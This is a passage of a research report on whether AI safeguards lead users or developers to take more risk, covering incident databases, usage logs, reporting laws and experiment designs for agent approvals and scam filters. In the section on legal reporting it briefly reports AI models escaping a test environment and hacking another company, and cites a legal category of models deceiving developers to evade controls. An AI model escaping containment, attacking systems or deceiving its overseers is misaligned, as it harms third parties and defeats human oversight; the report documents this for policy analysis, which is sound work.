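The last column uses the same formula, with d as the threshold, and assumes that people don't change their behaviour. It is only a rough guide for a change as large as 20 points. For weak protections, it is almost impossible to show that the offset is negligible.

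A full equivalence test checks for a large change in either direction. Only a rise in risk can cause an offset, so the researcher can just check whether the upper end of the confidence interval is below the threshold. The next table shows three possible studies of the measure with the 40% protective effect, where the threshold is 3.3 points.

| People in each group | Observed rise | 95% interval | Ordinary test | Larger offset ruled out? |
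|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0 points | −7.8 to 7.8 | Not significant | No |
| 2,300 | 0 points | −2.3 to 2.3 | Not significant | Yes |
| 10,000 | 1.5 points | 0.4 to 2.6 | Significant | Yes |

The largest study finds real risk compensation, but too little to matter by the chosen standard. The smallest finds none and settles nothing.

Choosing s means judging how much harm people should tolerate, and Dunn and Glidden show why a percentage alone may not be enough. They imagine a trial with 15 infections on a new HIV-prevention drug and 8 on the standard one. If 20 people would have caught HIV without either drug, the 7 extra infections are 35% of that number, a serious loss of protection. If 200 would have caught it, they are only 3.5%. Dunn and Glidden propose limiting both the extra infections per person-year and their share of the infections expected without treatment. A researcher could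 limit a behavioural offset in the same two ways.

The bacterial infections in PROUD give a rough example. At the upper end of the interval, 60% of men were infected instead of 50%, which means about 30% more infections per man if they occur at random. If exposure to HIV also rose by 30%, men would lose about 5% of an 86% protective effect, or 17% of a 64% effect, the lower end of the trial's interval. Both losses are below a limit of one quarter, so a trial too small to rule out a sizeable change in behaviour can still be large enough to rule out a serious offset against HIV. The same change in behaviour could still mean 30% more bacterial infections.

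## Data on AI use and AI incidents

To find out whether a defence (a protection outside the AI model, such as a bank's fraud filter) leads people to use AI less carefully, researchers need data on how much people use AI, how carefully they use it and how much harm results. As of late 2026, no single organisation holds all of this data. AI companies have most of the data on use, while outsiders mainly have reports of harm.

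### Public incident collections

The AI Incident Database is a non-profit collection that anyone can download in full. According to *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, a report from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, it had gathered more than 1,200 incidents since its launch in November 2020, including 279 since the start of 2025. The public submits news articles and other published sources, and editors group those that describe the same event. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines an incident as an alleged harm or near harm in which an AI system is implicated. Editors ask whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI.

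Editors count a near harm as an incident if something outside the AI system prevented the harm, but usually not if a safeguard built into the system did. For example, they count an incident if a fraudster clones someone's voice and a bank employee stops the victim's transfer. A defence could therefore stop every such transfer without reducing the number of incidents, so researchers studying defences have to count completed harms separately from near harms. Even then, news outlets probably cover stolen money more often than blocked transfers.

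The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a second collection. Its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* defines an incident as an event that leads to actual harm, and classes events that could plausibly lead to harm as hazards. The blocked transfer would be a hazard in the monitor but an incident in the AI Incident Database, although *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) describes the OECD's reporting framework and the database as working from the same definition.

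The monitor draws on a service that processes over 150,000 news articles a day, and language models identify the incidents and hazards. It processes events with a delay of one to four days. Later articles about the same event are likely to be recorded as separate events, so a scandal that stays in the news for months may be counted several times. The OECD also gives two different figures for the average number of incidents and hazards found each day, about 10 and 30.

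Both collections miss most harm. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) describes six filters that a harm must pass to be counted in a database. Someone has to detect the harm, recognise that AI played a part, keep a record and report it. The database has to pick up the report, and the event has to fit its definition. If half the cases reaching each filter passed it, the database would hold 1 in 64. If growing public interest then raised the pass rate at two filters from 50% to 60%, recorded incidents would rise by 44% with no change in harm.

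*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) uses Google search trends to separate rising attention from rising risk. This may remove part of a real increase, because serious incidents also make people search more. The paper's model also corrects for late reports, which can make a recent defence look better than it is. If only 60% of incidents normally reach the database within three months, the database will at first show 60 incidents for a quarter that had 100. Dividing by 0.6 recovers the 100, provided that reporting hasn't become faster or slower.

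Researchers can reduce the effect of media attention by counting only severe harms, since news outlets are more likely to report a death than a small loss. MIT publishes severity ratings that a language model assigns to the database's incidents based on the original reports. But severe cases are rarer, so researchers need data from a longer period to detect a change.

### Developers' misuse reports and usage logs

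Developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic publish reports about people who used their models for fraud, hacking or other banned purposes. Each company decides what breaks its rules, which cases to describe and when to publish. Outside researchers see the published cases and totals, but not the user accounts involved.

Companies that spend more on detection find more violations, as *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) points out, so a rising count may only reflect better detection. The paper combines several data sources into an incident index and compares it with usage. It argues that its estimate of falling risk is cautious, because better detection inflates the number of incidents. That holds only if detection has kept improving. If detection got worse, for instance because offenders learned to avoid the company's checks, the estimate would be too optimistic.

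Misuse reports are also mostly about criminals. Researchers studying behavioural offsets usually need to know whether ordinary users have become careless, which a report on banned accounts won't show.

Usage logs are much closer to what such a study needs. They can show whether a user approved each step taken by an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks by itself), gave it access to a bank account, or ran its code straight away. Because logs contain private conversations, companies have developed ways to study them without staff reading each one. In Anthropic's Clio system, for example, a language model summarises conversations and groups similar ones, and analysts see only groups above a minimum size.

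Publishing only totals for groups above a minimum size protects privacy, but it can hide rare and dangerous behaviour. Totals published at intervals also can't show whether existing users have become less careful or bolder people have joined. The company could find out by following individual accounts. Outside researchers could ask it to run an agreed analysis and release only the group results, though they would still depend on the company to run it correctly.

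Logs don't include a definition of an incident, so researchers have to decide in advance which acts count as risky. Logs also don't record what happens outside the service. For example, someone who copies an answer without asking a follow-up question may have trusted it blindly or checked it in a textbook.

### Fraud and cybercrime statistics

Police forces, banks and consumer agencies record crimes under ordinary legal definitions, whether or not the criminal used AI. The counts are large and often go back years, so they are useful for measuring whether a defence reduces total losses. Governments usually publish totals, but researchers often need permission to see individual cases.

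The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found little systematic data on how common or severe AI-enabled crime is. Victims may not report fraud because they are embarrassed or fear further harm, and they may not know that AI was involved. In one study the report cites, listeners mistook cloned voices for the real speaker 80% of the time. A count of "AI fraud" could therefore rise only because people had learned to recognise cloned voices.

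Data on total fraud avoid this problem but make a change in AI-enabled fraud harder to detect. If AI plays a part in 10% of frauds and those frauds rise by 25%, the total rises by 2.5%, which an economic downturn or a new type of scam could easily hide. Cyberattack data have a similar weakness. Bengio and colleagues found strong evidence that criminals and state-backed groups use AI, but considered it uncertain whether AI had increased the overall scale and severity of attacks.

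Surveys can reach victims who never reported a crime. In a survey of over 16,000 people in ten countries, which Bengio and colleagues also cite, 2.2% said that someone had generated intimate images of them without their consent. Two surveys of that size could reliably detect a rise to about 2.7%. The questions would have to cover only the past year, because the share of people who have ever been victims can keep growing even when new cases become rarer.

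### Incident reports required by law

California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, requires developers of the largest AI models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) lists four kinds:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, that results in death or injury
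- harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

Even serious events can fall outside this list. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. Pho (2026) reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the law did not cover the attack. Everyday carelessness, such as letting an agent pay the wrong supplier, fits the definition even less. The reports will probably be too few for a statistical study of how carefully people use AI.

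New York's RAISE Act creates a similar duty from January 2027, though its deadlines differ from California's. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a law firm's summary, notes that the final version shares some key definitions with California's law.

| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Usual deadline | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer determines, or has good reason to believe, that an incident occurred |
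| Deadline if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Who can report | Developers and the public | Developers and the public |
| Individual reports open under public-records law | No | No |
| First public summary | January 2027 | January 2028 |

The New York rules are in New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026), and State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* gives the date of California's first summary. Both states will publish only anonymised totals. CalMatters (2025) pointed out that California's summary therefore won't identify which models pose a threat. Researchers also won't be able to tell whether both states' totals include the same incident, so adding the totals could count it twice.

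The European Union's AI Act defines serious incidents more broadly, to include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. Developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk must report these incidents to the authorities without undue delay. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) quotes a draft of the Act's code of practice that called for developers to reconstruct the chain of events and analyse the root cause. That could reveal whether a user had stopped checking an agent's work, but outside researchers would need the regulators' cooperation to see the reports.

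*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) lists evaluating safety measures as one use of incident reports. To do this, researchers need to know which model was involved, what the user did and what protection was in place. Anonymised summaries of the reports may omit all three.

### Choosing a denominator

OpenAI reported over 800 million weekly users in October 2025 and 1.2 billion in September 2026. If the risk per user stayed the same, incidents involving its products would rise by about half. Someone who looked only at the number of incidents might conclude that people had become more careless.

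Comparisons between companies have the same problem. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 incidents, linked OpenAI to more incidents than any company registered with the American securities regulator except Alphabet, Google's parent company. Both have an enormous number of users. According to the study, media-based collections also over-represent large, English-speaking AI companies.

Aviation has a good denominator. The AI Incident Database notes that deaths per passenger mile have fallen 81-fold since 1970. Weekly users are a poor equivalent for AI, because someone who asks one question a week counts the same as someone who leaves an agent running all night. Better options are the number of tasks run, the number of actions that agents take, or the hours they work without anyone checking. The choice can reverse the conclusion, as these invented figures show:

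| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Change | Change in incidents per unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents | 100 | 240 | ×2.4 | |
| Weekly users | 800 million | 1,200 million | ×1.5 | +60% |
| Tasks run | 40 billion | 96 billion | ×2.4 | 0 |
| Unsupervised agent hours | 100 million | 400 million | ×4 | −40% |

If a defence encourages people to leave agents unsupervised for longer, the extra hours are part of the behavioural offset. Dividing incidents by unsupervised hours hides that part, just as counting deaths per cigarette hid the extra smoking in Wilde's example. Researchers should therefore treat unsupervised hours per user as an outcome. They can still use incidents per unsupervised hour to find out whether each hour has become more dangerous.

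AI companies can count tasks and agent actions on their own services. Cloud providers hold some of the data for models they host, and businesses that use agents can best measure how often staff check the work. Nobody has a complete count for open-weight models, which people can download and run on their own computers.

### When the model changes along with the defence

Developers update their models every few months, so a new model may well arrive while a defence is being introduced. Suppose banks adopt a payment check that would cut losses from agents' mistakes by 30%. A month later, a new model lets agents handle larger payments, which raises losses by 20% even though users are as careful as before. Losses fall by only 16%, because 0.70 × 1.20 = 0.84. A before-and-after comparison would give an offset share of 47% when the true share is zero. If the new model instead made fewer mistakes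 and so cut losses by 20%, losses would fall by 44% in total, and the comparison would give an offset share of −47%, as if people had become more careful.

A difference-in-differences comparison removes the new model's effect if customers of banks with the check and customers of banks without it adopt the model at the same rate, and it affects both groups in the same proportion. Comparing users of the same model version is safer. Some developers let business customers stay on a fixed version for a time, so researchers could compare those who gain the defence with those who don't while both groups use that version.

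Researchers need to know exactly which version of an AI system was used. Atherton and McGregor warn that a product can change substantially while keeping its name, and their database records a model only when its name is known. Usage logs are a better source, but researchers also need to check that the agent's tools and built-in safeguards stayed the same, since these can change without a new version of the model.

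Customers who stay on an old version may be more cautious than those who upgrade, so the result may not apply to everyone. The comparison also misses anyone who responds to the defence by switching to a riskier model, so researchers should measure how many people switch in each group. Developers may also respond to the defence by releasing riskier models. Studying that would require their release records.

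### When a new rule changes the count

A new reporting duty causes a jump in recorded incidents even if nothing else changes, which is another detection effect. According to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, OpenAI called for California to extend SB 53 after the Hugging Face attack. Its proposal would require developers to monitor models during training and testing for conduct that could break through another company's security. If California made such events reportable, the state's count of incidents would rise because of the new rule.

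The state could measure how much a wider definition raises the count by recording incidents under both definitions for a while. Suppose officials normally record 40 incidents a year, then record 100 in the first full year under the wider definition. During a six-month overlap, they find 45 incidents under the new definition, 20 of which also meet the old one. The new definition therefore covers 2.25 times as many incidents. Dividing 100 by 2.25 gives about 44 incidents under the old definition, a rise of 11% instead of 150%.

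That estimate is uncertain because the overlap contains so few cases. The 95% interval for the share of incidents that meet the old definition runs from about 30% to 59%, so about 30 to 59 of the 100 incidents could meet it. That could mean anything from a fall of a quarter to a rise of nearly half, even before allowing for chance variation in the yearly counts. A longer overlap would reduce the uncertainty, and officials could also mark every later report to show whether it meets the old definition.

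Double recording works only if incidents are still counted under the old definition in the same way as before. If a new law also makes companies search harder for incidents, they will find more that meet the old definition too, and the correction won't remove that part of the jump. An independent series that the law doesn't affect, such as a regular survey of victims, would help reveal that part.

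The OECD changed how it classifies events in November 2024 and has been applying the new method to its earlier records. Relabelling makes the classification consistent over time, but it can't recover incidents that no news outlet reported. Atherton and McGregor note that merging duplicate entries for a company can also change its past total without any new incident, so researchers should save a dated copy of the data they use.

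### What each source could show

| Data source | What it could show | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Public incident collections | Kinds of harm that occur, and large changes in severe cases | Depend on publicity and have no measure of exposure |
| Developers' misuse reports | How criminals use AI, and how their methods change | Counts rise with spending on detection, and companies choose what to publish |
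| Usage logs | Whether the same people give agents more freedom or check them less | Companies control access, and harm outside the service is missing |
| Fraud and cybercrime statistics | Whether total losses fall after a defence | Many victims don't report, and records seldom identify AI's part |
| Repeated surveys of the public | Changes in the share of people harmed, including those who never reported it | People may not know that AI was involved |
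| Incident reports required by law | Rare, severe failures, with details of the cause in some cases | Outsiders may see only anonymised totals, and new duties cause jumps |

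## Designing tests of whether protections make people use AI less carefully

Usage logs can show that people check an AI agent's work less often than before, but not that a protection caused the change. Finding the cause requires a comparison designed to test for it, and the right comparison depends on whose behaviour might change.

Ordinary users may check an agent's work less if they expect someone else to catch or reverse its mistakes. Potential victims, such as bank customers, may become less wary of strangers' calls if they think the bank stops scams. People who misuse AI have no reason to feel safer when a bank installs a filter, because it protects their targets. They may instead give up, try harder or look for easier targets.

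### Offset and displacement

Criminologists use the word **displacement** when offenders move to less defended targets. Displacement reduces the total benefit of a defence, as a behavioural offset does, but the people the defence protects have not become less careful. For example, if the customers of two banks lose a total of 100 at each bank to scams, and one bank installs a filter that would prevent 40% of its customers' losses, some scammers may switch to the other bank's customers.

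| Losses to scams | Bank with the filter | Other bank | Both banks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the filter | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| After, if nobody responds | 60 | 100 | 160 |
| After, if customers become less wary | 75 | 100 | 175 |
| After, if scammers switch banks | 60 | 115 | 175 |

Total losses are 175 in both of the last two rows, so a researcher with only the totals would calculate an offset share of 37.5% in either case. Using the other bank as a control group gives the right answer if customers became less wary. If scammers switched banks, the same comparison gives an apparent benefit of 55 and an offset share of −37.5%, as if customers had become more careful. The two cases also need different remedies, because installing the filter at the other bank would deal with displacement but wouldn't make anyone warier.

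Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) make a similar distinction in *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race*, a survey of 230 publications and records about AI in scholarly publishing. They count a change as evasion only if it responds to a control, as when an author paraphrases text to get past a detector of AI writing. Side effects, such as false accusations against honest authors, can arise without anyone trying to evade a control. The survey found many documents about new controls but much less direct evidence of how people adapted afterwards.

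### Security software and infected computers

The closest older evidence on ordinary users comes from computer security. Christin, Egelman and colleagues (2011), in *It's All About The Benjamins*, paid people to run an unknown program on their own computers for an hour. They recruited through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, and didn't tell people that the program ran a timer and reported which other programs were running. They raised the payment each week, from 1 cent to $1. Of the people who viewed the offer, 22% ran the program for 1 cent and 43% ran it for $1.

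In a study by Christin and colleagues, up to 766 of the 965 people who ran the program had security software. Malware was present on 17.6% of those 766 computers and 11.6% of the other 199. The researchers suggested that people with security software may take more risks because they trust it blindly.

The 95% interval for that difference runs from about 1 to 11 percentage points, so chance is an unlikely explanation, but others are more plausible. People may install security software because they have had an infection. Some malware is also disguised as security software, and the researchers, who could identify programs only by name, thought they had probably misclassified some. If a dozen of the infected computers had only fake security software, the difference would disappear. The comparison also leaves out everyone who refused to run the program, including any who refused because they were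 cautious about security.

Higher pay attracted people who seemed more careful. About 70% of those who ran the program for 50 cents or a dollar had an up-to-date version of Windows, compared with 54% of those who ran it for less. The higher-paid group also rated such programs as more dangerous. Christin and colleagues thought a false sense of security might have played a part, but people can accept a risk for a dollar that they would refuse for 10 cents without feeling any safer.

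The researchers randomly chose half the downloads to ask for full control of the computer, which made newer versions of Windows display a warning. This had no detectable effect on whether people ran the program. To test for risk compensation in the same way, they would have had to give security software to a random half of the participants and count how many in each half ran the program.

### Warnings that make other items look safer

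A warning on some items can also reassure people about the items without one. Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020), in *The Implied Truth Effect*, showed 24 news headlines, half of them false, to each of 5,271 Americans. A control group saw no warnings. In the other group, six of the twelve false headlines carried a note that fact-checkers disputed them.

In a second study, 1,568 people who share political content online said which headlines they would consider sharing. This time the warning group saw a red "FALSE" stamp on 12 of the 16 false headlines, and everyone knew that fact-checkers had examined 75% of the headlines.

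| False headlines | No warnings shown to anyone | With a warning | Unmarked, but shown among warnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy rating, from 0 to 1 | 0.220 | 0.187 | 0.229 |
| Share people would consider passing on | 29.8% | 16.1% | 36.2% |

Each stamp reduced sharing of that headline by 13.7 points, while sharing of each unmarked false headline rose by 6.4 points. With 12 stamped and 4 unmarked, the increases cancelled about 16% of the benefit. If fact-checkers had stamped only 4 of the 16 and the effects per headline had stayed the same, the increases would have been 140% of the benefit, and people would have shared more falsehoods than with no warnings at all. The increase per unmarked headline would probably be smaller, though, because a missing stamp is weaker evidence of truth when readers know that fact-checkers have examined only a few headlines.

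The readers' inference was also partly right, since most unmarked headlines in that group were true. Sharing of the true ones also rose, from 40.9% to 44.5%. When Pennycook and colleagues put "TRUE" stamps on most of the true headlines, readers could tell that an unmarked headline was unchecked, and they were slightly less willing to share one than the control group was.

Labels on some AI-generated images could similarly lead people to mistake an unlabelled fake for a photograph. To detect this, an experiment needs a control group that sees no labels. In the second headline study, the gap between stamped and unmarked false headlines within the warning group was 20 points. Without a control group, a researcher would have overstated the stamp's benefit by nearly half and missed its harmful effect on how people responded to the unmarked false headlines.

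### How often people let AI agents act unchecked

In their more cautious settings, coding agents ask permission before they run a command or change a file. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of these requests. Most commands are probably harmless and a careful user would approve them too, so the high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. The same users reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes, so they do read some of what it shows them. But a quarter of interactive sessions start with permission requests switched off.

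In a more telling test, Anthropic hired 1,053 people for a coding study and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command, which could not actually run. Only 143 people, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. The participants weren't working on their own code, so they had less to lose than real users. Anthropic was also arguing for its automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands.

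*From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) surveyed 203 developers, and 130 of them (64%) said they often approved at least one of seven types of agent action without close review. Their general code-review habits didn't predict this. Someone who reads an agent's code line by line may still approve a file deletion without checking it, so an experiment has to measure approvals directly.

Fatigue is the obvious explanation for much of this, since people who are tired of clicking will check less whether or not they feel protected. Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar requests and sometimes skipping review when they were short of time. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and users' files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of those, the user had let the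 agent act without asking, often to avoid hundreds of requests in a session.

The results of one experiment are harder to attribute to fatigue. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without a software background supervised a simulated agent through 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Some people approved or refused each action individually. Others first set standing rules (allow, ask or never) for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data.

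The people who set rules blocked 20 percentage points less of the overreach than those who judged every action (95% interval 8 to 32), although they faced about 11 requests instead of 18. They mostly chose "ask", and they personally approved 133 of the 148 unwanted actions that went ahead. Perhaps writing the rules made them feel protected. But the two designs differed in several ways, and Yan compares only the designs as a whole, so the experiment can't show that a feeling of safety was the cause.

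### Why growing trust is not yet an offset

People also give agents more freedom as they gain experience. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), people who have used Claude Code for fewer than 50 sessions let it act without any approvals in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions the figure is over 40%.

A user who finds that an agent makes fewer mistakes than they feared may sensibly check it less. This isn't a behavioural offset, because there is no new safety measure whose benefit could be lost. *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities* (2009) similarly argued that users may rationally ignore security advice if following it would burden them more than the attacks would.

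The experienced users may also differ from newer users in more than experience. Anthropic's figures cover users who joined after 19 September 2025, and the study appeared the following February, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions had averaged about five a day. People who use the agent that heavily may have wanted to give it more autonomy from the start. They also kept supervising it. They interrupted the agent in about 9% of its turns, compared with 5% for newer users, which suggests that some had switched from approving actions in advance to watching and stepping in.

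Because Anthropic's automated check is a safety measure, its figures can be used to calculate an offset share, though not reliably. In the test with dangerous commands, people let 86.4% through and the check let 11.0% through, which implies a protective effect of 87%. In real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check, a fall of 62%. Together, the 87% and 62% figures give an offset share of 29%, which would mean that users of the check had become three times as dangerous.

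That number is unreliable because users chose which mode to work in and the comparison covers only flagged sessions. The test commands were also obviously dangerous, so the check probably catches less than 87% of real mistakes.

The change in default could support a better comparison. From 14 August 2026, new sessions on Anthropic's individual and team plans used the automated check unless the user or an administrator had chosen otherwise, while Enterprise customers still had to opt in. A researcher with access to the logs could compare how the riskiness of people's tasks changed in the two groups. But a week earlier, Anthropic had stopped charging individual and team users for the check's computing costs, and cheaper use could also change what people ask for.

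### The argument that easy undo weakens care

Bhatia and Neuman (2026), in *Protecting the System, Stranding the User*, argue that easy and reliable ways to reverse an agent's mistakes may create moral hazard. They warn mainly that developers might let an agent act on less certain guesses about what the user wants, though they present this as a hypothesis and haven't measured it. Users have a similar incentive, since they have less reason to study a change they can reverse with one click.

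Easy reversal may also change how people treat actions that can't be reversed. A user who has stopped reading requests to edit files may stop reading requests to send emails too. Users might instead save their attention for the actions they can't undo. *Let the Agent Do It?* recommends that permission requests show whether an action is recoverable, which could help users do this. If so, they would review fewer actions overall and still be safer.

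### An experiment with an undo feature

Suppose a company sells an AI agent that handles files, email and payments for office staff, and keeps copies of every file the agent changes. The company truthfully tells a random half of the users in the experiment that changes to files are reversible for 30 days. It sends the others an equally long notice about something unrelated, so that the groups don't differ merely because one received a message. This half of the two-by-two design, in which everyone is protected and only belief differs, requires no deception.

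The undo has to work for people who don't know about it, or the groups won't have the same protection. Support staff could restore files for anyone who reports a loss. If an uninformed user asks whether a change is reversible, staff should answer truthfully, and researchers should still count that user in their original group.

The main outcome is the share of consequential actions that users approve without review. The researchers decide in advance which actions count as consequential, such as deleting or overwriting files, sending something outside the firm, spending money or changing who has access. An action counts as unreviewed if the user approved it without opening the details, or had set the agent to go ahead without asking.

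It is essential to include those automatic approvals. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 consequential actions and requests approval for each, and the user approves 300 without looking. After hearing about the undo feature, the user lets 500 actions run automatically and approves 100 of the other 500 without looking. The unreviewed share of requests sent to the user fell from 30% to 20%, but the unreviewed share of all consequential actions doubled from 30% to 60%.

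Participants may open the details without reading them, so the researchers could use Anthropic's method and insert a few dangerous requests that can't run, after warning all participants that they will be tested in some way. The researchers should also report reversible and irreversible actions separately, because a user who shifts attention from reversible actions to irreversible ones may be using that attention well.

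One secondary outcome is the riskiness of the tasks people give the agent. Raters who don't know which group a user belongs to can score the risk of each request before the agent starts. Without this measure, researchers would miss users who check the agent's work as carefully as before but now give it riskier tasks, such as reorganising the firm's accounts.

The other is the number of errors in emails and payments, which the undo doesn't cover. They play the part that pedestrians play in research on seat belts. In this example, the undo prevents 80% of the harm from file mistakes, and telling people about it leads them to make 50% more mistakes of every kind:

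| Harm | No undo | Undo, users not told | Undo, users told |
|---|---|---|---|
| File mistakes | 100 | 20 | 30 |
| Email and payment mistakes | 100 | 100 | 150 |
| Total | 200 | 120 | 180 |

Users lose 10 of the 80 units of protection when only files are counted, an offset share of 12.5%, and 60 of the 80 when all their work is counted, or 75%. The experiment has no group without the undo, so the company would have to estimate the no-undo column by auditing how much harm the undo prevents among uninformed users. Auditors should also find the errors by checking a random sample of actions in both groups. People who know about the undo have more reason to report mistakes, so relying on reports would create a detection effect.

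### Randomising firms instead of users

Colleagues talk, so if half the people in an office know about the undo, the rest may soon find out. The company can avoid this by giving everyone in a firm the same notice. But people in the same firm resemble each other, because they share managers, rules and types of work, so each extra person adds less information than a stranger would. The required sample grows by the **design effect**:

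design effect = 1 + (n − 1) × ρ

Here n is the number of users per firm and ρ is the within-firm correlation, which is 0 if colleagues are no more alike than strangers and 1 if they are identical. With 50 users per firm and a correlation of 0.05, the design effect is 1 + 49 × 0.05 = 3.45.

Suppose users' unreviewed shares have a standard deviation of 25 percentage points, and the researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point rise. By the same rule as before, with the variance of the shares in place of p × (1 − p), they need 16 × 0.25² / 0.05² = 400 users in each group if they randomise individuals. If they randomise firms, they need 1,380 users in each group, or 28 firms. Recruiting more users per firm helps little. With 200 users per firm, they would still need 22 firms in each group, and they would need at least 20 however many users they recruited from each.

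Randomising individuals can require fewer people than randomising firms, even if some uninformed users learn what the informed users were told. If a third of them found out and behaved like the informed users, the difference between the groups would shrink by a third and the required sample would rise from 400 to 900, still well below the 1,380 needed when randomising firms. Randomising firms would need fewer people only if more than about 46% found out. But uninformed users finding out would make the offset look smaller than it is, and researchers can't know beforehand how many will. Randomising firms is therefore safer when the aim is to show that an offset is small.

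In either version, the researchers should ask a sample of users at the end whether the agent's file changes are reversible. If 60% of the informed group say yes and 20% of the others do, the notice changed the beliefs of only 40% of people. A 2-point rise in unreviewed actions would then mean a rise of about 5 points among those whose beliefs changed. The agent's model and settings should stay the same in both groups throughout. The trial should last several months, since some people may not rely on an undo until they have seen it work.

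With 1,380 users per group and no real effect, the 95% interval would run from about −3.5 to 3.5 points, which would rule out a 5-point rise. Whether a smaller rise matters depends on the errors in email and payments, which are rarer and so take a larger sample to measure.

### A staggered rollout of a scam filter

A bank can't easily hide a well-publicised scam filter from half its customers, but it may not be able to introduce the filter everywhere at once. Suppose the bank introduces it in 24 towns over six months, four towns a month, and picks the order at random so that towns don't get the filter earlier because, for example, scams there are rising. Each month, the researchers compare how carefully customers act in towns that have the filter and in towns still waiting for it.

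The bank has to announce the filter town by town. A national advertising campaign would make customers feel protected in towns that don't have the filter yet, and comparing those towns with the ones that do would then hide any drop in caution.

A monthly survey in every town checks whether customers noticed the filter by asking if their bank screens payments for scams. If the share who say yes rises only from 20% to 25% when the filter arrives, too few customers have noticed it for unchanged behaviour to be evidence against risk compensation, as with Maine's seat-belt law.

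Choosing which outcome to measure is harder. Blocked payments are unsuitable because the bank starts counting them only when the filter is running. Losses through channels that the filter doesn't cover, such as gift cards, could rise even if customers were as wary as ever, because scammers may switch to those channels once the filter blocks transfers.

The researchers can get round this by sending harmless imitation scams themselves. In each town, they recruit customers who agree to receive some of these messages over the coming year, without knowing when. Everyone gets the same messages at the same rate, so a change in how many people respond reflects customers' behaviour, not scammers'. The researchers measure displacement separately by surveying real scam attempts.

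| Measure | If customers become less wary | If scammers look elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Responses to imitation scams | Rise | No change |
| Real scam attempts on the bank's customers | No change | Fall |
| Real scam attempts on other banks' customers | No change | Rise |
| Losses through gift cards | Rise | Rise |

People who have agreed to receive imitation scams will probably be more alert than usual. This is true in towns with and without the filter, but it may make the response to the filter smaller than it would be among ordinary customers. Each person should receive only a few messages, because people who fall for one may learn from it.

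The researchers should say in advance what result would count against an offset. Suppose the filter prevents half of all losses, and the bank will accept losing up to a quarter of that benefit. Harm from changed behaviour may then rise by at most 25%, by the formula for the largest acceptable multiplier. If 8% of customers in the waiting towns respond to an imitation scam, and losses rise in proportion to responses, then at most 10% of customers in the towns with the filter may respond.

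The results would count against an offset larger than a quarter if awareness of the filter rose substantially, say by at least 30 percentage points, and the whole 95% interval for the response rate in towns with the filter lay below 10%. If awareness rose and the whole interval lay above 10%, the results would be good evidence of a larger offset. Telling 8% from 10% takes about 2,900 people in each group, and more once the researchers allow for the similarity of people in the same town.

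## Designing tests of whether defences lead developers to release riskier AI

AI developers may also respond to defences, by releasing riskier models. If every company that makes DNA to order screened its orders, a developer might decide that a model with strong biology skills was safe enough to sell. Any extra harm from selling it would be a behavioural offset, even if the decision was sensible. No published study seems to have measured such a response.

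### What counts as a riskier release

A developer takes more risk if it releases a more capable model, gives a model to more people or to people it has vetted less carefully, publishes the weights instead of selling access, or does any of these sooner. A test should compare the developer's choices with what it would have done without the defence, not with its previous release, because models keep improving anyway.

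Researchers can combine these dimensions by estimating how much harm each release would cause if defences had stayed as they were. Suppose a developer would have given a model to 1,000 firms on 1 April, but because of a new defence it gives the model to 1,200 firms on 1 January. By the end of the year, firms have used the model for 14,400 firm-months instead of 9,000. If harm is proportional to use, the earlier and wider release would multiply harm by 1.6 under the old defences. If the new defence prevents half of that harm, total harm falls by 20%, compared with 50% if the developer had not changed its plans. The offset share is therefore (0.5 − 0.2) / 0.5 = 0.6.

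A wider release isn't always riskier. OpenAI's Daybreak programme gives security professionals access to its models for cyber work. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* reports complaints from some researchers that the limits on Daybreak's tier for defenders leave defenders at a disadvantage against attackers, who can use open-weight models with the guardrails removed. If they are right, giving more defenders access could reduce harm, and a researcher who scored every wider release as riskier would wrongly conclude that developers were offsetting their defences by taking more risk.

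### When danger is what holds a release back

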